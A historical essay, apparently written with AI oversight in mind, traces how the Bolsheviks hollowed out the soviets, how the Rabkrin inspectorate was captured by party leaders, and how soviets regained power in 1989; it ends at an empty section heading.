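The Petrograd city election of 18–20 June 1918 shows how a party could fight a fairly open campaign and still be sure of the result. Although VTsIK had just expelled the Mensheviks and SRs, both parties ran candidates. Factories still operating elected 260 deputies, of whom 127, just under half, were Bolsheviks. But the rules also gave seats to trade unions, district soviets, military units and the committees of factories that had closed. The unions alone sent 144 deputies. If just two-thirds of these were Bolsheviks, the party would have had 223 of 404 deputies, or 55 percent, before counting the other reserved seats.

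Rabinowitch concludes that the reserved seats guaranteed a Bolshevik victory. He also finds that the factory campaign was relatively free and intense, and that the party won back some of the support it had lost that spring. Shubin sees the election as a turning point, because from July the opposition in Petrograd's factories had to work more or less illegally.

The same election weakened the right of recall. Workers had been able to replace their deputy at any time, which in theory made a soviet more responsive than a parliament. Zinoviev and his colleagues dropped this principle and had all the deputies elected at once. Elsewhere, according to Anweiler, the authorities could remove deputies who fell out of favour. They also announced elections at very short notice, which left opponents little time to organise, and added appointed representatives of the trade unions and the Red Army to the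 soviets.

In September 1918 the Vyatka soviet adopted a Bolshevik motion that allowed only Communists and a small splinter group to have representatives. Party cells drew up the lists of candidates in factories and army units, and where there was no cell, a party committee had to approve the list. The party could also send one voting representative for every ten deputies. In Petrograd, Communists held 1,500 of the soviet's more than 1,800 seats at the end of 1919. The other deputies included 300 independents, 10 SRs and 3 Mensheviks.

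Some local officials refused to hold elections. In a complaint from late 1918, residents of a rural district in Novgorod province said they had gathered to demand a new vote after their chairman's term expired. They said he came out with a revolver, declared that he would die before leaving his post, and fired on the crowd.

### Money, orders from above and small presidiums

Local soviets also had less and less to decide. The 1918 constitution required them to carry out orders from higher bodies, which could also cancel their decisions, even on purely local questions. Anweiler explains that local soviets depended on grants from VTsIK or the central commissariats. As a soviet like the First City District's took on courts, schools and food supplies, it needed far more money than donations could provide and became more dependent on the centre.

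The government had practical reasons for central control. During the food shortages of spring 1918, soviets seized one another's supplies. Shubin describes how the Rzhev soviet accused the provincial authorities in Tver of taking 20 railway wagons meant for its district. One member proposed seceding from the province. In May the government gave the food commissar dictatorial powers over supply and put the food departments of local soviets under his control. Other departments followed. Under the later system of "dual subordination", a department answered both to its local soviet's executive committee and to a commissariat in Moscow.

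Shubin argues that the government could instead have given each soviet a clearly defined set of powers and negotiated with it within those limits. A strict hierarchy was simpler, and it suited a party that was already trying to monopolise power. The need to coordinate the soviets during the food crisis does not explain why they also had to lose their opposition deputies.

Within each soviet, power passed from the full assembly to an executive committee and then to a presidium of a few people. Sakwa (1987), in *The Commune State in Moscow in 1918*, reports that the presidium of the Moscow soviet met 123 times between November 1917 and March 1918. A small group that met constantly could handle the large amount of urgent business more easily than a full assembly. In the summer of 1918, for example, the presidium of one Moscow district soviet was installing water boilers in the streets against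 cholera, opening schools for adults and planning the vegetable harvest. But the full assembly met less and less often, so the deputies had fewer chances to supervise the presidium.

Near the front, revolutionary committees with unlimited powers replaced the soviets altogether, and these were often identical with the local party committee. Kamenev, who led the Moscow soviet and had no reason to exaggerate the problem, described the soviets that remained at the Seventh Congress of Soviets in December 1919. He said the war had taken the best workers from the cities, and some provincial and district capitals struggled to form a working soviet at all. Plenary sessions often "waste away", he said, and general sessions were rare. When the deputies did meet, they only accepted a report or listened to a speech.

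The villages were different, because the state had trouble reaching them. In June 1918 the government created committees of poor peasants to help requisition grain. These committees pushed aside or dissolved many village soviets, and that December VTsIK ordered new elections under the direction of the committees, which could exclude anyone they disliked. Yet independents continued to dominate the lowest soviets. A revolutionary committee in Vyatka observed that nobody checked whether villages had carried out their orders, and so the village became "completely independent". Some rural soviets existed only on paper, which left them powerless but did not give the party much control over the village.

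### The party fraction

Soviets with a Communist majority did not always obey the party. Shubin finds that in the spring of 1918 local Communists still gathered around the soviets, where the important posts were. In Kaluga the head of the provincial government, Vitolin, made decisions without consulting the city's party committee. After he led a drunken raid on a monastery in April, the committee removed and arrested him. Investigators from Moscow ruled that the committee had no right to arrest him. Vitolin's supporters then formed a provincial party committee headed by him, and he ran the province for some time longer.

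In March 1919, the Eighth Party Congress resolved that Communists should fill all soviet posts with the party's most loyal members and win practical control over all the soviets' work. They were to do this through party fractions, whose members had to vote as the party committee above them instructed. Where these members held a majority, the soviet adopted whatever the committee had decided.

In early 1918 Zinoviev, as leader of a Bolshevik soviet, could tell the party's city committee not to interfere. Once the fraction rule applied, Communist deputies who did that were breaking party discipline, no matter how many of them agreed. Independents could still speak and vote, but they could not change the outcome in a soviet like Petrograd's, where Communists outnumbered them five to one.

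Some party members objected. The Democratic Centralists wanted to restore the rights that the constitution gave to local soviets, and opposed VTsIK's dominance over them. Aleksandra Kollontai, a leader of the Workers' Opposition, criticized the party for distrusting the people it claimed to represent. "We are afraid to let the masses do things themselves", she wrote around 1920. But neither group proposed letting other parties compete for power.

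### Luxemburg's prediction and the defence from civil war

Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist revolutionary active in Germany, had foreseen much of this in 1918. She admired the Bolshevik revolution but thought the soviets could not remain active while the government suppressed political life across the country. Without general elections, a free press, freedom of assembly and open debate, she wrote, "life dies in any public institution", and only the bureaucracy stays active. She expected a few dozen party leaders to rule, occasionally inviting an elite of workers to applaud their speeches and approve their resolutions unanimously.

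Kamenev's description of the soviets in December 1919 closely fits this prediction, but he blamed the best workers leaving for the war, whereas Luxemburg blamed the loss of political freedom. Both probably contributed. The shortage of capable people explains why a soviet might meet rarely or work badly, but Luxemburg's argument also explains why the deputies who did attend had so little to argue about.

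The Mensheviks proposed a remedy in July 1919, in a manifesto called *What To Do?* They wanted free elections by secret ballot, regular re-election of soviets and their executives, and freedom of the press and assembly. They also wanted VTsIK to resume debating and passing all laws, and they called for universal suffrage and the abolition of the death penalty and the Cheka, the political police. Universal suffrage would have changed the constitution, which denied the vote to traders, clergy and employers, but most of the programme only asked the government to follow the existing constitution. Anweiler reports that the Bolsheviks had to admit this. They answered that there could be no "developed democracy" in "a beleaguered fortress", and accused the Mensheviks of sabotaging the revolution.

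Hostile armies, foreign intervention and hunger threatened the government for much of 1918–1920. Rabinowitch's *Coping with Crises in Civil War Petrograd (May-July, 1919)* examines how this struggle for survival affected the development of the authoritarian system. Emergencies gave central authorities good reasons to direct food, troops and transport, and made it harder for local soviets to meet.

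The timing still weakens the defence. Red Guards dispersed the Yaroslavl soviet in April 1918, more than a month before the Czech Legion's revolt. Sakwa finds that the party and the new state institutions already dominated political life by the time full-scale civil war began. Simonova and Sokolov, who studied Tula and Ryazan provinces, date the start of the one-party system to the spring of 1918. The war seems to have extended and hardened a practice that the Bolsheviks had started when they began to lose elections.

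In February 1921, with the main fighting over, VTsIK's Presidium announced new elections and told the soviets to meet regularly and deal with all important questions. The announcement supports the Bolsheviks' claim that the war had interrupted normal soviet life. But it did not allow the other parties to compete freely, and within weeks the sailors of Kronstadt were demanding freely contested elections.

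### Kronstadt, 1921

The sailors at Kronstadt, the naval base outside Petrograd, had been among the Bolsheviks' most loyal supporters in 1917. By early 1921 many of the sailors there were recent recruits from Ukraine who shared the peasants' anger at grain requisitioning. In late February strikes spread through Petrograd after the authorities cut food rations and closed factories. The city's leaders declared martial law and brought in troops, and the Kronstadt sailors sent a delegation to find out what was happening.

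On 28 February 1921 the crew of the battleship *Petropavlovsk* adopted a resolution. They first demanded immediate new elections to the soviets, with free campaigning beforehand, because the existing soviets did not "express the will of the workers and peasants". The Kronstadt soviet's term was about to expire, so an election there was due anyway. The crew also demanded freedom of speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left-wing socialist parties, the release of socialist prisoners, equal rations, and an end to the party's political units in the armed forces. On 1 March more than 10,000 people approved the resolution at an open-air meeting, despite the objections of Kalinin, VTsIK's chairman.

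The rebels' most common slogan was "All power to the soviets and not the parties", a revision of the one under which the Bolsheviks had taken power. They did not want a parliament such as the Constituent Assembly, and they asked for no freedoms for former landowners or capitalists. About 300 delegates met on 2 March to prepare the election and chose a provisional revolutionary committee. They arrested three Communist officials but tried to win over ordinary party members, 776 of whom, nearly a third of the local membership, resigned.

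The government called the revolt a White conspiracy, pointing to former tsarist officers at the base who had joined it. Anweiler rejects this, since the Bolsheviks had appointed those officers and the rebels turned down the officers' proposals to attack the mainland. They also declined supplies offered by the SR leader Viktor Chernov. The rebels hoped to reach an agreement with the government. But a mutinous fortress so near Petrograd was a military threat whatever the rebels intended, especially with peasants in revolt in Tambov province.

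Trotsky demanded the unconditional surrender of the Kronstadt rebels on 5 March 1921. At the Tenth Party Congress, which met during the revolt, he justified one-party rule on grounds that did not depend on the war. He said the party had a "revolutionary historical birthright" to maintain its dictatorship even when this clashed with the passing moods of the workers. Lenin agreed with him on this. The congress condemned the Workers' Opposition and banned organised factions within the party.

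A first assault across the frozen Gulf of Finland failed on 7 March. Many soldiers were unwilling to fight, and some openly refused, so the party sent 300 delegates from its congress to rally them and brought in elite units. The troops entered Kronstadt on 17 March and ended the last resistance the next morning. They shot hundreds of rebels on the spot and sent hundreds more to prisons in Petrograd, while a few thousand escaped over the ice to Finland.

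## The Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, a Soviet oversight body, 1920–1934

The People's Commissariat of Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, or Rabkrin, audited and inspected the rest of the Soviet state from 1920 to 1934. In its early years it was too weak to inspect anyone properly. By the late 1920s it was one of the strongest institutions in the country, but it served the party leaders. Lenin had wanted it to help check their power.

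Rabkrin is a closer match than the soviets for an AI oversight body because its job was to inspect the state, not govern it. Remington (1982), in *Institution Building in Bolshevik Russia*, explains that the Bolsheviks' word for this work, *kontrol*, mainly meant monitoring rather than executive authority. A soviet lost its purpose once somebody else made the decisions, but an inspectorate can still do its job if it finds out what the decision-makers are doing and gets someone to correct their mistakes.

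Rees (1987), in the conclusion to *State Control in Soviet Russia*, treats state control as central to the Bolsheviks' problem of building a state. They had rejected the Western liberal idea of the state, and by 1920 they had silenced most of the opposition that might have exposed officials' mistakes, so they needed another way to learn what their own departments were doing.

### Ordinary workers as inspectors

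VTsIK founded Rabkrin on 7 February 1920 to replace the Commissariat of State Control. Stalin had headed the old commissariat and went on to head Rabkrin until 1922, according to Baron's *Rabkrin*. Remington thinks Stalin headed the old commissariat in name only, since few records show him doing anything there, and that his deputy Avanesov almost certainly ran it.

The Inspectorate was novel because ordinary working people would do the inspecting. Lenin set out his ideas in notes written in January 1920 and published in 1928 as *Remarks on and Addenda to Drafts for Rules for the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*. He wanted all working people, and "literally every woman", to serve in turn. Illiterate workers and peasants would start as listeners or witnesses, while literate people who had passed some kind of test would have all or nearly all of an inspector's rights. They would usually visit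 an office two or three at a time, to avoid wasting the clerks' working hours. Each province would also send one or two non-party peasants to the central office, and more when transport allowed.

Lenin wanted the party and the trade unions to check how much these people were learning about running a state. The scheme was therefore meant to provide training as well as oversight. These aims could conflict, because a worker who served only briefly had little chance of catching an experienced official who was hiding something.

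The historian Roger Pethybridge thinks mass participation in Rabkrin existed in name only by 1922. But Mitrokhin (2024), in *Formation of Soviet control bodies (1926–1934)*, describes the authorities as still looking after 1926 for an acceptable model of control and for ways to involve workers in it.

A permanent staff, which grew quickly, did most of the work. The tsar's audit office had about 3,000 employees in 1917, its Soviet successor had 10,000 in 1920, and Rabkrin had 12,000 by 1922. Many of the staff had worked for the tsarist office. Few were Communists, and their pay was poor.

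### The right to look and the right to propose

A statute of November 1923, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Rabkrin Established*, sets out Rabkrin's powers. Rabkrin could investigate any state body, central or local, as well as cooperatives and any organisation that received a state subsidy. It could demand documents and summon officials to testify in person. It also examined the state budget and appraised the work of senior officials.

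Rabkrin's power to act on its findings was much narrower. It could close other departments' efficiency bureaus, some research institutes and rival inspection groups. Otherwise it could only "propose" that a department remove a defect or punish or dismiss an official. A department head who disagreed had to submit objections immediately. If Rabkrin rejected them, the dispute went to a higher state body under a rule the government adopted in 1924.

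Many inspectorates work this way, and a power to propose can be effective if the higher body usually supports the inspectors. But this made Rabkrin's strength depend on its standing with the people above it. The secret police remained entirely outside Rabkrin's supervision and, according to Rees, answered only to the Politburo.

### "The slightest authority"

In September 1921 Lenin read a draft Rabkrin report on a fuel shortage and sent Stalin a critical letter, which *Pravda* printed in 1927 as *Tasks of the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*. According to the report, accounting at the Central Timber Board, which supplied firewood, was faulty. Lenin agreed but asked what Rabkrin had done about it. The board had appointed a new director around March, and senior Rabkrin officials had sat on many fuel commissions that winter and spring. They could have advised the director in writing in March,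 then checked the accounts in April and every month after that until the accounts were in order.

The director, Danishevsky, said that he had sent travelling inspectors to every province. Lenin suspected that Danishevsky's clerks were misleading him, and complained that Rabkrin's report did not mention the matter. The report's author also seemed not to know that two other government commissions had already reached one of its conclusions. This was one draft by one section, but it illustrates a general problem. Inspectors can make little use of the right to demand documents if they have not studied a subject well enough to know what to ask for.

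By early 1923, when he was seriously ill and writing his last articles, Lenin judged Rabkrin more harshly. In *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923), he wrote that it did not "enjoy the slightest authority" and that no Soviet institution was worse organised. He challenged its chiefs to say honestly what practical purpose it served. He dismissed five years of attempts to improve the state machine as bustle that looked like work but clogged up the institutions.

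### Lenin's remedy

That January, Lenin (1923) had proposed cutting the staff to 300 or 400 people in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*. If he meant the whole payroll, Rabkrin would have kept at most one employee in thirty. Those who stayed would be highly paid and carefully screened. In the later article, he added that officials hired directly would need recommendations from several Communists and passing results on tests about the state apparatus and management.

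A smaller staff might have been more competent, but ministers could still have ignored it. Lenin wanted to give Rabkrin authority by combining it with the Central Control Commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. The party congress would first elect 75 to 100 new members to the commission, all of them workers and peasants, with the same rights as members of the Central Committee. Some of the commission's members would attend every Politburo meeting and examine the papers beforehand. They were to ask questions and verify documents without letting anyone's authority stop them, including that of the General Secretary, a post Stalin had held since 1922.

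Lenin expected people to object that merging a party institution with a state one was improper. He replied that the Politburo and the foreign commissariat already worked together in this way, with good results. But the foreign commissariat's job was to carry out the leaders' policy, so it benefited from working closely with them. Rabkrin's new members would have to question the leaders' own papers, and working closely with them could make that harder. The party congress would elect these members and they would have equal rights with the Central Committee, but this would protect them only while the congress was willing to elect people who might trouble the leadership.

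### What the party adopted

Trotsky later wrote that everyone else at the Politburo meeting on Lenin's first article, including Stalin, Kalinin and Nikolai Bukharin, opposed both the plan and its publication. He said they agreed to print the article because they could not hide it from the party, and then set about weakening the plan. Trotsky was a rival of the people he accused, and he also claimed that Lenin had aimed the plan solely at Stalin's power. That last claim seems too strong, since Stalin had already left Rabkrin and Lenin wanted its current chiefs to stay. But the decisions of the Twelfth Party Congress in April 1923 support Trotsky's account of how the leadership handled the proposals.

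| | Lenin's proposal | What the party adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Central Control Commission | 75 to 100 new members | A smaller enlargement |
| Meetings with the Central Committee | Joint meetings of all members every two months, with equal rights | Only the commission's presidium could attend, without a vote |
| Access to the Politburo | A set number of members at every meeting, with the papers at least a day ahead | Three members of the presidium could attend |
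| Head of Rabkrin | The existing commissar to remain | The Central Committee to choose a member of the commission's presidium |

Rees concludes that these changes removed the radical core of Lenin's scheme. The party did merge the two bodies, under Valerian Kuibyshev, who had opposed the plan, according to Trotsky. The Central Committee now chose the head of the body meant to help supervise it. Rabkrin's central staff also eventually came close to the size Lenin wanted, with no more than 513 employees at the end of 1929.

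### A source of votes for the leadership

The Central Control Commission was formally independent. Nobody could belong to both a control commission and a party committee, and the Commission could investigate even Central Committee members. Getty's *Pragmatists and Puritans* (1997) finds that Stalin's faction took control of it quite early. Its leading figures were loyal to Stalin, and they treated dissent in the party as a breach of discipline, which brought political disputes under the Commission's authority.

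The joint meetings Lenin had wanted took place thirteen times in the 1920s. He had hoped they would make the leaders better informed and less subject to personal influence, but Stalin's supporters used the commission's votes to enlarge their majorities against Trotsky and other opponents. The additional members would have served as a check only if they had been independent of the majority.

Local control commissions in the provinces had a similar problem. They were in theory elected, but the party committees they policed decided who sat on them. By the late 1920s the commissions did little more than run errands for those committees.

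The commissions still helped some people, routinely reversing between half and three-quarters of the party expulsions appealed to them. In the Western Region, around Smolensk, the regional commission readmitted 55 percent of the people local organisations expelled in 1931, and Moscow readmitted another 4 percent. Rabkrin's central complaints bureau received 4,000 complaints in 1927 and 43,000 in 1929, many of the later ones from peasants protesting the collectivisation of their farms. A dependent inspectorate could correct a local official's mistake, but the peasants' main grievance was a party leadership policy that Rabkrin itself supported.

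### Rabkrin against the industrial managers

Fitzpatrick (1983), in *Politics of Soviet Industrialization*, describes Rabkrin under Kuibyshev as rather ineffectual and mostly interested in administrative theory. This changed soon after Sergo Ordzhonikidze, a close ally of Stalin, took over in 1926. Between 1927 and 1930 Rabkrin investigated almost every branch of industry. It usually recommended a smaller budget and a higher production target than Vesenkha, the ministry for industry, wanted. Factory managers began taking their grievances to Rabkrin, and Vesenkha's chiefs ordered them to stop.

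Rabkrin's longest fight was with Southern Steel, a Ukrainian group that wanted to rebuild all twelve of its plants, including the large works at Stalino, now Donetsk. Rabkrin objected that rebuilding would be expensive and would reduce output while it lasted. In August 1929 the Central Committee sided with Rabkrin. Ordzhonikidze later told a party congress that keeping the old furnaces running would produce 2.4 million tons of pig iron in 1932–33, a third more than the 1.8 million Vesenkha had planned. By then the equipment was deteriorating alarmingly fast.

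Rabkrin had a reasonable case. Both sides brought in foreign experts, and the chairman of the State Planning Commission mostly agreed with Rabkrin. But the two sides were not arguing on equal terms. After Rabkrin accused Southern Steel's technical director, Adam Svitsyn, of carelessness and waste, the Central Control Commission ordered his dismissal, and the secret police arrested him for "wrecking", or economic sabotage. The alleged wrecking included asking for new investment at Stalino and for the replacement of worn-out equipment, the position Rabkrin had been arguing against.

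At the party congress of 1930, Sergo Ordzhonikidze attacked Vesenkha's record, and delegates received a booklet of extracts from secret police interrogations of arrested experts. The booklet named several of Vesenkha's senior Communists. Kuibyshev, who by then headed Vesenkha, advised his managers not to argue, saying, "Through the lips of Sergo speaks the party." One delegate complained that Rabkrin had become more of a "punitive planning organ" than an inspectorate.

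Fitzpatrick suggests that Rabkrin acted as the Central Committee's agent in industry. It had some independence, since Ordzhonikidze had ambitions of his own and Rabkrin's leaders showed little enthusiasm for persecuting experts. Rees ranks it among the most powerful institutions in the country by 1929–30. Yet the riskiest economic decisions of those years were the production targets the party leaders favoured, and Rabkrin pushed for higher ones.

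In 1921 Rabkrin failed because it lacked the knowledge and standing to make departments change. By 1930 it had plenty of standing, but it owed this to the leaders whose decisions most needed checking, and they had captured it. Better staff and stronger backing from the top could fix a weak inspectorate, but once the inspectorate depended on those leaders, more backing from them would only make it more dangerous to everyone below them.

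### The inspector takes over the ministry

In November 1930 Ordzhonikidze became head of Vesenkha, the ministry he had spent four years investigating, and took many of his inspectors with him. The following year, former staff of Rabkrin or the Central Control Commission headed nine of Vesenkha's eighteen sectors. Rabkrin's investigations of industry became infrequent and routine, which Ordzhonikidze had probably arranged before he took the job.

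His views changed with his position, and he soon favoured more realistic targets and protected his experts. In 1932 he gave Svitsyn a senior post at the Magnitogorsk steelworks. The inspections had depended so heavily on one politician and his allies that they declined once he had a reason to want fewer.

The Seventeenth Party Congress abolished Rabkrin and the Central Control Commission in 1934. It created a weaker Commission for State Control, attached to Sovnarkom, and a separate Party Control Commission under the Central Committee. Baron argues that Rabkrin was abolished to strengthen the economic ministries. Stalin told the congress that the Central Control Commission had existed mainly to prevent a split in the party, and that the party now needed a body to check whether officials were carrying out its decisions.

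Getty doubts that Stalin abolished the Central Control Commission to gain control of it, because he already dominated it. Of the 25 full members of its last presidium, 12 joined one of the new commissions and 6 others rose to the Central Committee. The more likely purpose was to take inspection away from the regional party bosses, since Moscow would now appoint the inspectors in each region. The bosses resisted, and by 1938 the leadership had largely stopped using the Party Control Commission for inspection too.

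## What powerless soviets were still used for, and how they regained power in 1989

The party abolished its inspectorate in 1934 but kept the soviets, which lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. For most of that time they had no say over major policy, but they turned party decisions into law, ran local services and passed citizens' complaints to officials. The leadership loosened its control of their elections in the mid-1920s and took it back within a few years. When it loosened control again in 1988, some soviets regained real authority and used it against the government in Moscow.

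### The campaign to revive the soviets

In many villages in the early 1920s, most people did not vote. Salamatova, in *Absenteeism in the Context of the Soviet Electoral Campaign of 1920s*, describes official responses that ranged from cancelling elections to making the electoral system more democratic. According to Wikipedia's *1925 Soviet Union local elections*, the 1924 results were invalid in 40 percent of rural districts because turnout fell below the required 50 percent. Yakhutl (2017), in *Elections of Soviets on the Don and Kuban*, calls the cancelled elections of autumn 1924 rigged. He attributes the cancellation partly to rivalry within the party and partly to a search for compromise with the peasants.

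*Campaign on Soviets Revival and Cancellation of Autumn Elections in 1924* (Dmitrievtseva and Esikova, 2012) links the campaign to "revive" the soviets to "Facing the Countryside", a slogan the Central Committee adopted in October 1924. The committee wanted to gather active non-party peasants around the party so that the party could lead the rest. According to Sablin, the Politburo instructed local party organisations in January 1925 to nominate more people from outside the party, stop imposing candidates and take appeals seriously. Among peasants and Cossacks, they could bar only those who had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war.

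Kalinin, who championed the policy, said voters could criticise individuals but not the party's programme. The electoral system also protected the leadership, because each level of soviets still chose the level above. Independents won seats in the villages but rarely reached the national Congress.

Even so, voters removed Communists from soviets in several regions, and Cossack opponents of the party won control of some soviets in the Don and Kuban. In October 1925 the Politburo warned that kulaks, or prosperous peasants, were gaining influence. Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev, by then allied in opposition, complained in 1926 that the open elections strengthened the "petty bourgeoisie". The majority kept to the policy of open elections in 1927, although officials also disqualified more voters.

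The policy ended when the leadership turned to forced industrialisation and collective farming. The leadership postponed the 1928 elections for a year, and the number of people without a vote rose from about 3 million in 1927 to 3.7 million in 1929. In 1930 it twice ordered new elections because many soviets were "contaminated with alien elements" and had failed to lead collectivisation. Kalinin now wanted soviets to be "combat organs" for the party's policy and expected that purging them would mean breaking the constitution. The soviets had gained no legal protection in 1925, when their elections became freer because of Politburo instructions that the Politburo could later change.

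### A parliament with one candidate per seat

In 1935 Stalin began to replace the electoral system, expecting political benefits at home and an advantage in propaganda against fascism. The constitution of 1936 gave nearly every adult an equal, direct and secret vote. Urban votes no longer counted for more than rural ones, and traders, clergy and employers were no longer barred from voting. A Supreme Soviet with two equal chambers, one of them for the nationalities, became the only legislature. This was also the first Soviet constitution to mention the party, which it called the "leading core" of all working people's organisations, including those of the state. The Congress of Soviets adopted the constitution unanimously and without debate, although the new system abolished the Congress.

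The leadership at first expected contested elections. In February 1937 Andrei Zhdanov, a senior party official, told the Central Committee to be ready to face "hostile candidates", and in June the committee still expected a contest. By October it was telling non-party organisations to nominate candidates jointly with the party, which left one name for each seat. Getty thinks that reports of growing opposition changed Stalin's mind. Sablin adds that party doctrine had already made a contest doubtful, because Stalin treated any victory by a hostile candidate as a failure of party work.

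The election took place on 12 December 1937, during the mass arrests of the Great Terror. Official turnout was 96.8 percent, and the approved candidates received 98.6 percent of the votes for one chamber and 97.8 percent for the other. On these figures, about 3 million people did not vote, and more than a million others turned up but did not support their candidate. The Politburo had decided beforehand that about 20 percent of deputies should come from outside the party, and 23.9 percent did.

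The first Supreme Soviet held twelve sessions between 1938 and 1945, each lasting a few days at most. Its only disagreement came in January 1938, when a deputy from Ukraine asked to change the schedule because evening meetings kept members from Moscow's cinemas and theatres. Another deputy called this disrespectful, and the chamber voted the proposal down. Sablin finds no other divided vote until October 1988.

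Between sessions, the deputies went home to their jobs. *Legislative Authority in the Soviet Political System* explains that a Presidium, which had 37 members by the 1960s, acted in the Supreme Soviet's name while they were away. But the Presidium met only four times in 1971 and seven times in 1972, and it too voted unanimously. Party officials drafted the laws and even wrote speeches for ordinary deputies. Mironov, in *Collective Portrait of Deputies of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR*, describes the Supreme Soviet's assigned work as approving the party's decisions and turning them into law.

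Some officials wanted the Supreme Soviet to do more. In 1953 Kliment Voroshilov, the new chairman of its Presidium, complained that it met once a year instead of the two times the constitution required, and that it passed no major laws. His efforts led to better rules for pardons and awards. In the late 1960s Central Committee staff proposed a "working" parliament that would deal with everyday issues, but they did not succeed. The 1977 constitution instead gave the party's leading role a more prominent place, in Article 6.

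### What deputies and local soviets could still do

The soviets' name had given the leadership legitimacy since 1917, but an assembly like this had several other uses. One was to give conquests a legal form. In 1940, after occupying Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the Soviet Union organised uncontested elections there. The new parliaments asked to join the Union, and the Supreme Soviet accepted them.

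The Supreme Soviet also received foreign politicians, including 217 official parliamentary delegations between 1955 and 1980. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who helped arrange such visits, found them a strain. He wrote in his diary in 1985 that American legislators really influenced policy, while "in our country they only applaud".

Much of a deputy's real work took place outside the sessions. The writer Ilya Ehrenburg, a deputy from 1954 to 1966, thought his main job was handling requests from voters, especially for housing and work. He also helped a group of voters get a Catholic church built, though local officials obstructed it.

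The leadership learned about problems from complaints, which sometimes also led to a solution. Between January 1982 and February 1983, the Presidium received 2,200 letters about health care alone, and other soviets received more than 152,000. The Presidium's acting chairman summarised them in a report on wrong diagnoses, bribery, missing medicines and hospitals without hot water. The report was confidential, so the public could not use it to hold anyone responsible.

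Deputies could do least for people in conflict with the state. A journalist who had watched them work in the late 1930s recalled that most appeals concerned arrests, and that deputies could only forward these to the prosecutors or the secret police. In November 1937 Nina Maistrakh, whom the authorities had resettled after arresting her husband, asked for a passport, a job and permission to move. Three months later, local officials reported that she was working as a statistician and was "content".

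Stephen White's *Political communications in the USSR* studies citizens' letters to party bodies, state bodies and newspapers. The number of letters had risen considerably since the 1950s, and a growing share made general proposals rather than personal complaints, though less so at the local level. Officials often ignored critics and sometimes punished them.

Local soviets had more practical responsibilities, including housing, health care, transport and construction (*Soviet Local Politics and Government*, 1983). In *Political Participation in the USSR*, Friedgut (1979) examined local councils, elections and neighbourhood committees from 1957 onwards. He interviewed deputies in Moscow and in Kutaisi, Georgia, and Soviet emigrants in Israel. He found that citizens could sometimes "fight city hall" and get officials to act, but that attempts to widen participation through the soviets had limited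 success at best.

In *Conceptualizing Political Participation in the USSR* (1984), Hahn reviews this and other research and argues that contact with deputies mattered far more than voting. He also describes an earlier dispute over Jerry Hough's 1976 argument that scholars should define participation the same way for the Soviet Union and the West. Donald Barry answered that participation in Soviet public organisations was a sham, and Rigby pointed out that citizens could not organise public opposition to their leaders. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hahn counts involvement in carrying out decisions as well as in making them. By his definition, a tenant who got a leaking roof repaired through a deputy had participated, even with no say over how much housing the state built.

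After fieldwork in Moscow in 1979–80, Michael Urban concluded that officials dominated deputies by controlling the information they received, which may explain why deputies found it hard to go further. Hahn, who interviewed deputies and watched soviets at work for his book *Soviet Grassroots* (1988), was still moderately optimistic. He found that citizens had "some chances to participate meaningfully" in local government and that these could expand.

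National deputies had little influence even over the state budget. The Supreme Soviet's commissions examined it and sometimes changed it, but Sablin finds that the changes came from above. Leaders of the republics could at least use the commissions to complain about centralisation.

Similar assemblies elsewhere could also be useful to citizens and rulers without having much effect on policy. The Supreme Soviet became a model for legislatures in countries that depended on the Soviet Union, including most of Eastern Europe, Mongolia and North Korea. Sablin concludes that none of them really deliberated over laws. Their tasks were to connect the ruling party with the population, teach its ideology and bring different social groups into one state. In Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, a comparative study cited by Hahn found that people participated through personal contacts and community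 work rather than elections.

### The party opens the elections

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, wanted to use the soviets to push through economic and political reforms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Soviet Challenges Party Dominance*, he hoped that a stronger legislature would help him get around bureaucratic resistance and win popular support. In December 1985, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev proposed contested elections and a year-round parliament. A party conference unanimously approved Gorbachev's plan in the summer of 1988.

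The plan created a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 members. Voters would elect 1,500 of them, half from districts of equal size and half from districts based on nationality. Official organisations would choose the other 750, including 100 from the Communist Party. The Congress would then elect a smaller Supreme Soviet, which would meet twice a year for three or four months at a time. Gorbachev described this as a return to the old congresses of soviets and denied that he was introducing "parliamentarism".

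By then some deputies in the existing Supreme Soviet were beginning to dissent. In October 1988, thirty-one of them voted against a decree on using internal troops to keep order. But on 1 December the Supreme Soviet approved its own replacement with only five votes against. The Congress of Soviets had also approved its own replacement in 1936.

The election of 26 March 1989 was only partly contested. There were 5,074 candidates, but 399 of the 1,500 directly elected deputies had no opponent, and party-controlled district meetings had filtered out many nominees. Turnout was lower than in the old uncontested elections. The official figures below come from Sablin. The earliest three are for local soviets and the rest are for national assemblies.

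| Election | Turnout | What voters could choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 50.7% | Some real choice of local deputies |
| 1929 | 63.2% | Less choice, with more people barred from voting |
| 1931 | 70.4% | Candidates expected to support collectivisation |
| 1937 | 96.8% | One approved candidate per seat |
| 1984 | 99.99% | One approved candidate per seat |
| 1989 | 89.8% | Several candidates in most districts |

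Turnout was highest when voters had no choice. Officials who had to report near-total participation had a strong incentive to pressure people to vote or to inflate the figures.

Boris Yeltsin, a party official who had fallen out with the leadership, won about 90 percent of the vote in Moscow. The Sakharov Foundation's *37th Anniversary* counts one Politburo member and five Central Committee members among the losers. The Politburo member, Leningrad regional party chief Yuri Solovyov, was the only candidate in his race but lost because a majority of voters crossed out his name. Soviet voters had always had the formal right to do this.

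Savranskaya (2019) argues that the party entered the elections without realising how much legitimacy it had lost. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1989) shows the leaders discussing the result two days later. Solovyov said that all seven of Leningrad's leading party, government and military candidates had lost. Yegor Ligachev, a conservative, compared the press to that of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and wanted to put some newspapers under the Central Committee. Vadim Medvedev said that Communists had been competing against each other, and that the party had allowed "a procedure that weakens party control".

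About 87 percent of the new deputies were party members or candidates for membership. Under the fraction rule of 1919, that majority would have settled every vote in advance. But many of these deputies had won their seats by criticising party officials, and their voters expected them to continue. Gorbachev rejected tighter party control of candidates and told the Politburo that future elections would be contested too.

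### The Congress and the republics

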